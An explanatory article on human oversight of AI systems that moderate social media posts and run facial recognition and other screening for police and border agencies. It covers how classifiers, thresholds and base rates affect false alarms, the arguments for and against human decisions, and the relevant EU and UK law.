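# Human oversight of AI systems that moderate social media and track or regulate people's movement

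## How AI systems act on posts, accounts and people on the move

Social media companies use AI systems to remove posts and close accounts. Police forces, border agencies and road authorities use AI systems to pick wanted people out of crowds, check travellers against their passports, read number plates and spot drivers holding phones. Human oversight means any arrangement that lets people monitor, stop, correct or reverse what such a system does. Arrangements range in scale from a police officer comparing two photographs before approaching a stranger to a law that makes a platform open its records to auditors.

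Systems that moderate posts and systems that scan pedestrians' faces work in much the same way. A model gives each post or face a score, and anything above a cut-off chosen by people is either reviewed by a person or penalized automatically. Nearly all the posts are harmless, and nearly all the faces belong to people the police have no interest in. This imbalance has a large effect on how often an alert is wrong.

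### From upload to appeal

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules, or the law, on posts and accounts. A platform can remove a post, demote it (show it to fewer people), label it, or suspend the account behind it.

TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general, gives one of the fuller accounts of the process. When someone uploads a video, automated tools check its images, sound, title and text before anyone else can see it. If they find nothing, the video goes up. If they find a possible violation, the system either passes the video to a human moderator or, where its confidence is high, removes it. TikTok reserves automatic removal for what it considers the most clear-cut cases, such as nudity.

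Some of these tools recognise only content that has already been identified. To block known images of child sexual abuse, for instance, platforms compare each upload with lists of digital fingerprints, called hashes, that child-protection organisations maintain. Matching works well on copies, but it doesn't consider why someone posted them. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for moderation staff, gives the example of the same footage being posted by a human rights group to document war crimes and by a terrorist organisation as propaganda.

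Platforms rely on classifiers for new material. A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as hate speech. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model makes the prediction and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. A threshold is the score above which a system raises an alert or acts, and a platform can set more than one. For example, it might delete posts that score above 0.98, queue those between 0.7 and 0.98 for human review, and leave the rest alone (these numbers are invented).

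That queue goes to a reviewer, which here means anyone who checks a machine's output, whether a content moderator, a police officer or a border official. Meta (2024) ranks posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, rather than by when they arrived, so a mild insult with a dozen readers can wait. Posts also reach reviewers when users report them, and TikTok sends some videos for a second review once they have drawn a large audience.

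How often a person is involved depends heavily on the type of violation. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them by automation. The automated share was 99% for spam, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. Account terminations were automated more often than post and comment removals overall, at 105 million of 109 million.

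After a platform acts, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, gives users a right to reasons, to an appeal and to outside dispute settlement. The reasons can be brief. TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026) concerns text posted on 18 May 2026, which TikTok removed the same day for harassment and bullying in a decision it recorded as "Fully automated". The explanation gives the general rule and notes that automated tools both found the text and decided on it, but does not identify the offending words.

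A user who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the platform, and TikTok sends such appeals to human moderators. If that fails, a user in the EU can go to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The usual measure of the outcome is the overturn rate, the share of contested decisions that a later review reverses. Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", which divides the items restored by all the items automated systems acted on, contested or not. For Facebook and Instagram together, this rate was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. It will always look better than the usual overturn rate because most people never appeal.

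### From camera to street stop

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera against a watchlist. The watchlist is the set of people (or, in other systems, vehicles) that the operators want to find. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on the railways, describes a deployment from beginning to end.

A senior officer, normally a superintendent or above, first authorises the operation. Officers choose a watchlist, typically of several hundred to a few thousand people, and put up signs. As people pass the camera, software finds each face and turns it into a template, a set of numbers describing its features. It then scores the template's similarity to that of each person on the watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, these scores run from 0 to 1 and some police systems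 use a threshold of 0.6. If a score is above the threshold, the system raises an alert and shows an officer the two images side by side. Otherwise, the software deletes the template.

A score of 0.6 measures how alike two images are by one manufacturer's method, and does not mean there is a 60% chance that they show the same person. Other manufacturers use different scales. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested a rival product at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 for its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

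The officer now must judge the match, a step that College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls adjudication. Rain, glare, a head covering or a face turned downwards can produce a misleading score, and officers should allow for them. If the match still looks good, an officer usually approaches the person and asks questions. Under the British Transport Police policy, an alert alone cannot justify an arrest, search or detention, though officers may treat alerts differently in practice. The known hazard at this step is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

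Retrospective facial recognition compares a face in an existing image, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database of faces. In Britain, that database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. The search returns a list of the most similar faces, and a trained operator picks a match or rejects them all. The operator has more time to decide than an officer using live recognition on the street, but the task is harder in one respect. Unlike a live system, which looks for people the police already want, a retrospective search often produces the first named suspect in a case, and the right person may not be in the database.

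Number-plate readers convert a photograph of a plate into letters and digits and look those up in a list of vehicles. They fail when the camera misreads a character or the list is out of date, and a correct match identifies the car but not its driver. Road cameras that detect phone use or missing seat belts need no watchlist, because a classifier examines each picture for the offence, much as a moderation classifier examines a post. In passenger screening, an airport gate compares one traveller with one passport photograph, so the common mistake is to reject the rightful holder, who then goes to an officer. Other screening systems use booking data to score travellers for risk before the travellers arrive, or search luggage scans for forbidden objects.

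### Where a person can stand

People can intervene at several points in these sequences. The strictest arrangement is a human in the loop, where a person must approve each output before it takes effect. It applies to Facebook posts that wait for a moderator's decision and to stops that follow a live facial recognition alert. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk ones, including human oversight.

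Human oversight can provide less control than the phrase suggests. In live facial recognition, a person approves each decision to approach someone, but the system scans faces without individual approval. Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) acknowledges that people who walk through the camera's zone cannot opt out. Reviewers also see only what the system flags, so they can correct false alarms but not misses, such as a threat that scored too low or a wanted man whose face the software failed to match.

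With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, after Meta launches a classifier, its staff track how many posts it acts on and how many appeals succeed, and they investigate if the numbers look odd. In the railway police's version, an inspector or more senior officer, the "Silver Commander", supervises the whole deployment and can suspend or end it.

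A person can also review a decision afterwards, if someone appeals or complains. This takes far less work than checking every decision, because only contested cases are reviewed, but by then the post has already been removed or the person stopped.

Institutional oversight means controlling the whole system through approval, rules, audit and public reporting, rather than reviewing single decisions. Before Meta lets a new classifier act on Facebook, it runs the tool in a mode that only logs what it would have done, and human reviewers check the log. British Transport Police must hold a debrief within 31 days of each deployment and record true and false alerts by perceived age, sex and race. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a shift towards more capable models, with most of the company's people working on institutional oversight. They write the policies, train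 and test the models and measure the results. They also still make some individual decisions, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

A false positive is a harmless post or an uninvolved person that the system wrongly flags. False positives can seem common or rare depending on the total they are divided by, and in a recent police trial, different totals gave very different rates.

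Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia ran live facial recognition from marked vehicles in 100 deployments at 43 locations. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures: 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect, and 122 arrests. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is the 9 incorrect alerts divided by all the faces scanned. This follows the College of Policing's definition of a false alert rate and measures how likely the camera is to pick out a passer-by who is not on the list. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how likely that alert is to be wrong, which is 9 out of 292, or 3.1%, nearly 5,000 times higher than the force's figure.

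An earlier update from the same trial showed the same gap. It reported more than 905,000 faces, 209 alerts and 8 errors, so the error rate was 0.0009% of faces but 3.8% of alerts. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about those interim numbers, asks police to publish both rates, along with the interventions that follow and any errors discovered later.

The Western Australian result is good by either measure, but the human check did not catch every error. UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, cites the police commissioner as saying that officers spoke with all nine people and arrested none. In those cases, comparing the images did not prevent the approach, and the mistake came out only in conversation. The nine errors also do not include anyone on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed.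 To measure such misses, a force has to send its own staff through the crowd with their faces on a test watchlist.

The share of wrong alerts also depends heavily on the error rate per face. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports a laboratory test of the algorithm that two British forces use. The algorithm had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist and, with 10,000 images on the list, at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone who was not on it. At that false-alert rate, the system scanning the Western Australian crowds would have produced about 230 false alerts alongside the 283 correct ones, and 45% of all alerts would have been wrong. The actual false-alert rate there was about 1 in 153,000.

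Moderation involves much larger numbers. Suppose that users upload 100 million harmless posts and 100,000 that break the rules, and that a classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts. It flags 95,000 violations and 1,000,000 harmless posts. Fewer than 9% of its flags are correct, even though most people would call the classifier 95% or 99% accurate, because there are a thousand times as many harmless posts as violations. allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya* puts TikTok's worldwide removals for April to June 2026 at 188.3 million out of 42.2 billion videos, or about 0.4%, so the proportions in this example are plausible.

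Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through. The first row below shows the case just described, and the other two show what might happen to the same posts at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 8.7% |
| Middle | 80,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 61.5% |
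| High | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 98.0% |

At a minute per post, reviewing everything above the low threshold would take about 2,280 eight-hour shifts. A platform could instead delete posts above the high threshold automatically and send reviewers only those between the middle and high thresholds. That queue holds 79,000 posts, which would take about 165 shifts. However, 1,000 harmless posts would be deleted without anyone looking at them, and the people who posted them could only appeal. The platform would also leave up 20,000 violations unless users reported them.

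No threshold eliminates both false positives and false negatives, and a better model only reduces the trade-off between them. The people who choose the threshold therefore decide who bears the errors, long before any reviewer sees a case. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* notes that in the laboratory test of the British live facial recognition system, lowering the threshold to 0.58 or 0.56 increased false matches and spread them unevenly between demographic groups.

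British police chiefs faced the same choice over a system for generating investigative leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to reduce bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell Liberty Investigates which threshold police now use.

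## The case for a human decision before anyone is restricted

Some lawyers, campaigners and religious leaders hold that a machine should never restrict a person on its own. They think someone must look at the case and decide before a platform closes an account or an officer stops a passer-by. They argue that restricting someone means exercising power over them, and that whoever holds that power should have to consider the case, listen to the person's reply and answer for the result. They can object on these grounds even if a classifier makes fewer mistakes than a tired moderator.

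Supporters of human review before a restriction also care about timing, because a later correction can't undo some harms. If a platform removes a post on the eve of an election, a successful appeal can restore the post but not the readers it would have had that day. Someone who is searched in front of their neighbours may get an apology, but the neighbours will still have seen the search.

### Seeing what is particular to a case

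A classifier scores a case by its resemblance to earlier cases. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from others. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) quotes an early version of this idea, Aristotle's remark that there are matters on which nobody can "pronounce rightly in general terms", and notes that German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related complaint about courts: the authority of predictive algorithms rests on facts about populations, whereas the law's authority has traditionally rested on careful study of the individual.

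The argument is strong when police use facial recognition in the street. Suppose officers compile a watchlist one night that includes a man wanted for missing a court date. He surrenders to the court the next morning, and a camera then matches him to the list. Arresting him would be wrong, even though the match is correct. A better algorithm or a higher match threshold would not help, because neither the photograph nor the watchlist shows that he surrendered.

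It is less clear whether people judge case by case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions, even though judges are trained professionals who are legally expected to consider each case individually. If judges mostly follow a few cues, a moderator with a long queue probably does too.

That finding weakens the claim that people usually decide each case individually. It does less to weaken the argument for having a person there for unusual cases, since a decision tree could predict nearly all of a judge's rulings and miss only the few in which the judge noticed something unusual. The same paper suggests that we may want people to follow a rule in most cases but keep the power to override it when the data contain errors or the case is strange.

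Reviewers can also tailor decisions too closely to individual cases. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on why legislators put people into automated systems, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that every case differs from every other in some way. If reviewers adjust for these differences by default, they treat people in the same situation differently.

The argument has also weakened for online posts since Binns made it, because a large language model can now read a user's explanation ("I was quoting the man who threatened me") and take it into account. But on the street, the relevant facts still tend to come out in conversation, as they did when police in Western Australia spoke to the nine people their system had wrongly matched.

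### Giving reasons and hearing the reply

A human reviewer can explain a decision and change it after hearing the affected person's response. According to Crootof and colleagues, a legal system is legitimate partly because people get to tell their side, which they can only do if they know what they are responding to. Some deep learning models are too complex for even their designers to explain. TikTok's explanation for the text it removed in May 2026 was inadequate for the simpler reason that it omitted the offending words, which left the user very little to dispute.

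Michigan's system for detecting fraudulent unemployment claims, MIDAS, was not used for moderation or policing, but it shows how badly automated decisions can go. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked, charged people with fraud if they did not respond, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of findings in which a human reviewer had taken part.

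The claimants nominally had a chance to reply, but nobody was in a position to notice that those who stayed silent had not seen the question. The human reviewers did better than the machine, but by less than the comparison first suggests. They still got nearly half of their cases wrong, and they may have handled a different mix of cases. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

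Experiments suggest that people mind being handled by an algorithm, for several reasons. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies in which participants judged the fairness of algorithmic decisions that came with different styles of explanation. Participants complained that the decisions were arbitrary, relied on generalisations and treated people without dignity. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles, so rewriting an automated notice may do little for someone who sees only one version.

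Crootof and colleagues also cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them. However, their views depended far more on whether the data had been collected for that decision or bought from elsewhere.

Perceived legitimacy is a poor test, because having a person explain a decision can make it easier to accept whether or not the explanation is true. Psychologists have long argued that people invent reasons for their choices afterwards. But even an invented reason gives the person affected something to challenge. If an officer says "you look like the man in this picture", the person can show a driving licence as evidence of who they are.

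This only works if the officer is free to act on the licence. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, cites the rule from the American case *Morgan v. United States* that "the one who hears must be the one who decides". A helpline worker who can only read out the system's decision fails that test.

### Letting someone off

People can also see that someone has broken a rule and decide to do nothing about it. An officer may simply send home a man who broke his curfew to collect a sick child. Designers can build leniency into a machine, such as a margin above the speed limit or a warning before a suspension, but only for the types of cases they think of in advance.

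American sentencing offers some evidence that people with discretion tend to use it leniently. Legislators introduced mandatory guidelines to make sentences uniform, and Crootof and colleagues describe such laws as a rudimentary algorithm. The Supreme Court later gave judges back much of their discretion. A legal study they cite found that judges who ignored the guidelines nearly always chose a sentence below the recommended range. Jotwell's reviewer argues that people in the power of a bureaucracy should be able to plead with someone who viscerally understands what prison, poverty or public shame would mean for them.

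Discretion can also be used unfairly, so a right to a human decision doesn't guarantee a merciful one. An officer might let off a teenager who reminds him of his son and search the next one. Since nobody records the stops that don't happen, the pattern would be hard to find.

Many reviewers have no power to show mercy. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman describe content moderators who follow rigid workflows and meet demanding quotas. Under such a workflow, leaving a post up out of sympathy counts as an error.

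### Dignity

The argument from dignity holds that it is wrong for a machine alone to judge a person, even when it judges correctly. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, traces this idea's role in data protection law and the historical roots of the disputes over it. On this view, a system that makes an important decision from stored records treats a human being as an object. One European legal scholar called these records a person's "data shadow".

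Pope Leo XIV made this argument to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes his warning that a person on a target list or in a border control database may be "reduced to a mere data point". He said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force need "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he also asked for ways to examine and challenge decisions about the use of AI, with remedies for any harm.

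His standard plainly covers an arrest, but it is harder to apply to a deleted comment. It also requires more than a human presence, since an officer who approves alerts without looking at them is neither effective nor informed.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the dignity argument. In the strong version, human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane. In the weaker version, a person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering the circumstances or hearing a complaint.

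The strong version of the dignity argument is difficult to defend, because a moderator who clicks "approve" all day would satisfy it. Griffin and Stallman do not believe that anyone's dignity is served by letting every user demand a quick glance from a badly paid worker on the other side of the world. The moderator has dignity too, and the work involves looking at disturbing material for hours. The weaker version can be defended, but its content comes from the arguments about individual justice and reasons. It explains why those things matter without adding a separate demand.

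A human check also does nothing for people who object to the scanning itself, which is over before any officer sees an alert.

### Someone to answer for it

People harmed by a decision need somebody to hold responsible. The Pope opposed legal personhood for AI partly for this reason, saying it would leave victims "to confront a faceless entity".

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) states the problem more exactly, using American administrative law. A government agency must give an individual notice and a chance to be heard before ruling against them, and it normally has to consult the public before making a general rule. An automated system does both at once. When programmers turn a policy into code, they settle questions that the policy left open, and the system then applies their answers to thousands of people who were neither heard nor consulted. For example, the threshold in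 a facial recognition system works as a general rule about how much resemblance justifies an officer's attention, yet most of the public never hears of it.

Citron proposes structured quality control, in which investigators take over part of the work that opposing parties do in a hearing. She also proposes ways to make the rules in the code more visible and accurate. She does not call for a person to be involved in every decision, so her diagnosis supports the demand for answerability better than it supports individual review.

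Individual review can even make things worse by putting blame on the wrong person. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer who has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision may fairly take responsibility for it. A reviewer without these becomes what M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for a failure that someone else could have prevented. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as rubber stamps. An officer who approves a false match after a two-second look might face a disciplinary hearing, while the managers who chose the match threshold and the company that sold the software do not.

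### Nine jobs for a person in the loop

These arguments are reasons to involve different people. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in an automated system can play and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they mean. The examples in the table are invented.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for circumstances, counter bias | An officer rejects a match because the man in the photograph has a scar |
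| Resilience | Take over or shut down a failing system | A supervisor ends a deployment after a run of false alerts |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | A moderator tells a user which sentence broke which rule |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A border official hears a traveller's account before refusing entry |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A named superintendent answers for the watchlist |
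| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | A company advertises that "people review our bans" |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A platform closes only as many accounts as its staff can approve |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | A staffing agreement keeps an official beside every passport gate |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | A helpline worker explains the appeal form |

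The best person to correct face matches might be a specialist who is unusually good with faces and works from images in a quiet room, but that specialist never meets the people in the images and so cannot hear them out or let them off. The superintendent who answers for a deployment may never see an alert. A slow reviewer provides friction even without catching any mistakes, and a manager who speeds up the work will remove that benefit without noticing.

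In some roles, keeping a human reviewer to save a job can be bad for the people whose cases the reviewer decides, if the reviewer makes more mistakes than the machine would. Griffin and Stallman think job protection is an especially bad reason for keeping human reviewers in content moderation, given what the jobs are like.

The corrective role includes both catching individual errors and countering bias, which are different tasks. Crootof and colleagues suggest that lawmakers in the EU and Colorado may have required human checks on facial recognition to counter bias, after research found that face-analysis software made more errors on Black women than on white men. A reviewer can spot a wrong match by comparing two photographs, but spotting bias requires comparing error rates across many people.

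### What the EFF asks of platforms

Digital rights campaigners have turned parts of this case into demands on social media companies. York and McSherry (2026) made eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a July paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group.

The main argument is that automation should help human moderators rather than replace them. Software can flag and rank posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Users should be able to appeal and explain themselves, and human moderators should decide appeals promptly.

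Other recommendations concern the whole system. Companies should disclose when and how they use automation and audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. They should also hold outside vendors to the same standards and publish assessments of their effect on human rights. The last two recommendations are for governments, which should not force platforms to automate moderation or dictate technical choices in order to favor or disfavor particular kinds of speech.

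Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta showed that algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means 77% of the deletions, not 77% of all such posts, but either would be terrible. Human review might have caught many of those errors, but it would have been little use unless the moderators knew the dialect and the politics.

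The EFF endorses the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards that allow companies to remove posts and suspend accounts without a prior human decision when they have sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the automated process. Nobody has found a way to staff human review before every removal on a platform the size of Facebook. In practice, the EFF wants people to decide difficult cases before action is taken and contested cases afterwards.

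### When European law requires a person

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, a critical study of the idea, Huq (2020) observed that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely. European courts and legislators have since clarified the right and, in places, narrowed it.

The case starts with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*) if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing an account that earns someone a living might well qualify, but losing one comment probably would not.

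An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention after the decision, state their view and contest the outcome. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone.

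The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. EU data protection authorities have advised that human review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected suspected fraud. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

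In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted this, neither company would have had to answer for the automated step, since the bank could say that it didn't know how the score worked. The court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

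The same reasoning could reach beyond credit. Suppose a supermarket buys facial recognition alerts from a security company and its guards eject everyone who triggers one. The alert is then in effect the decision, even though humans carry it out. Police investigations are covered by a separate directive instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of that directive bans solely automated decisions that seriously harm someone's interests unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. EU law on airline passenger data also requires a manual check.

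Britain has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations on what is meaningful. This puts the old guidance against token reviewers into statute. But the Act also lets organisations automate most significant decisions without fitting one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. For most purposes, Britain has therefore replaced human involvement before a decision with the right to obtain it afterwards.

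Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including the biometric data used in facial recognition. The Act makes a similar change for police. A force can withhold the usual safeguards if they would prejudice an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates how companies design high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, which experiments have found in many kinds of reviewer. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. Content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it is regulated mainly by the DSA, which requires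 qualified staff to supervise platforms' decisions on complaints.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's preamble softens this a little by allowing one of the two to be the system's operator. Passport gates are exempt because they confirm a claimed identity rather than search for an unknown one.

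The larger exception allows EU or national lawmakers to drop the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule is therefore weaker for authorities that can detain or deport people than for users such as stadiums and shopping centres.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for biometric, policing and border systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's restrictions on live facial recognition by police have applied since February 2025. Where national law allows such use, a judge or independent authority must normally approve it in advance, and police cannot make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. The EU also postponed the Act's equivalent rule for retrospective searches, so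 until December 2027 suspects identified from a still image must rely on the older police directive.

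## The case for letting machines decide most cases

Large platforms, and some of the lawyers who study automated government, want machines to decide ordinary cases while people write the rules, hear appeals and take unusually difficult or serious cases. Hardly any of them want to remove people altogether. When Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely more on AI to enforce its rules, it said people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Machines would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as cases involving drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

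Supporters argue that machines should be compared with the human reviewers that platforms and police forces can actually provide, who may be contractors with thirty seconds per post or officers with their own prejudices. Meta says it tests each new system against its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently does better than current methods. That standard is sensible, but Meta designs the test and judges the results itself.

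### More flags than people can read

The invented classifier flags 1,095,000 posts, of which 95,000 break the rules. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 9,100 hours, or 1,140 eight-hour shifts. Each violation found would take reviewers nearly six minutes. If the flagged posts all came from one day, the platform would need about that many shifts every day to review a single type of violation.

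In a submission to EU regulators, Meta said that large platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year and that people could reasonably review only a small fraction. At 30 seconds each, a billion decisions would occupy about 4,600 full-time reviewers for a year.

Human review looks more manageable in Facebook's EU figures. In the first half of 2025, automation removed about 19 million ordinary posts and comments in the EU. At 30 seconds each, about 180 full-time reviewers could have checked them all in that time, and checking the 105 million automated account closures would have taken nearly 1,000 more. These estimates are optimistic, since the work spans many languages and nobody can judge a long video in 30 seconds. They also leave out Instagram and every post that Facebook demoted. Even so, Meta could afford to have people check many more of its decisions. The number of decisions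 is a good reason not to review every piece of spam, but a weaker reason to close someone's business account without a human check.

Extra staff would not help with violations that only show up as a pattern. Meta gives the example of someone logging in to an account from a new location, then changing the password, then the profile. A person looking at any one of these steps would probably think it harmless, but Meta's system identified the combination as a takeover.

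### Harm that spreads while a post waits

In March 2019 a gunman used Facebook to live-stream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. The company later said that fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, but that it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours, over 1.2 million of them at upload. Checking those copies at 30 seconds each would have taken human reviewers 12,500 hours. Until a reviewer reached each copy, Facebook would have had to leave it up or hold it back.

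But Facebook's automated tools had missed the original broadcast, and the company learned of it from the police. People made the first judgement, and machines then repeated it more than a million times. This is a strong case for automation, but only for material that someone has already identified.

Lawmakers also value speed. EU law gives a platform one hour to take down terrorist content after a national authority orders its removal. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* reports that authorities issued more than 3,400 such orders between July 2023 and October 2026. That is about three a day across all platforms, and an official has already assessed each one, so a small night shift could handle them without a classifier.

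A platform can have a machine hide a suspicious new post at once and a person review it soon afterwards. A mistake then delays the post by a few hours, which is tolerable unless the post is urgent.

### Two moderators, two answers

Rules are unfair if the outcome depends on who reviews the case. Platforms rarely publish how often two of their moderators disagree about the same post, but they have sometimes published error rates. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that its review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. If two moderators each get one post in ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18% of posts. They will disagree less often if they tend to get the same posts wrong.

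Clearer definitions may not help much. Björn Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people to judge German tweets about refugees and showed some of them Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Agreement was very low, and the definition did not improve it. The participants were not trained moderators, who would presumably agree more often.

A fixed classifier gives the same post the same score every time, but it also repeats its mistakes on every similar post. Arabic speakers found this when Meta's terrorism filters deleted their nonviolent posts. Running the classifier again will not correct a mistake, whereas a second human moderator might notice what the first one missed. But engineers who find a fault in the classifier can fix it for everyone at once, which no manager can do with thousands of moderators.

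### What the work does to moderators

Even critics of automation accept that it could spare people some terrible work. EFF calls this the main benefit of automation, since moderators often see horrific material for little pay, with devastating effects on their mental health.

The best-known evidence comes from a lawsuit in Kenya, where Facebook moderators sued Meta and Samasource, the contractor that employed them in Nairobi. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of them. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that he found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81%. TIME reported in 2022 that some moderators in the Nairobi office took home as little as $1.50 an hour.

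These moderators had volunteered for assessment as part of their claim, so we can't use the figure to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators generally. But if it's even roughly right for this group, every additional human check on violent material puts a serious burden on the moderator, rather than on the user or the platform.

Automation moves some of this harm to the people who label examples to train the models, and EFF points out that they face similar conditions. They may need to see fewer images in total, because each example can help a model classify many posts. Better pay, shorter shifts and psychological care would also help, and a platform could provide them without automation.

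### Officers, cameras and drivers

Supporters of automated traffic enforcement worry most about bias among police officers. An officer decides which car to follow, whether to search it and whether to let the driver off, and nobody checks most of those choices.

Emma Pierson and colleagues (2020) analysed nearly 100 million American traffic stops in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*. Officers find it harder to see a driver's race after dark, and because the time of sunset changes through the year, the researchers could compare stops made at the same time of evening in daylight and in darkness. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, which suggests that race influenced the daytime stops. The researchers also found that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers.

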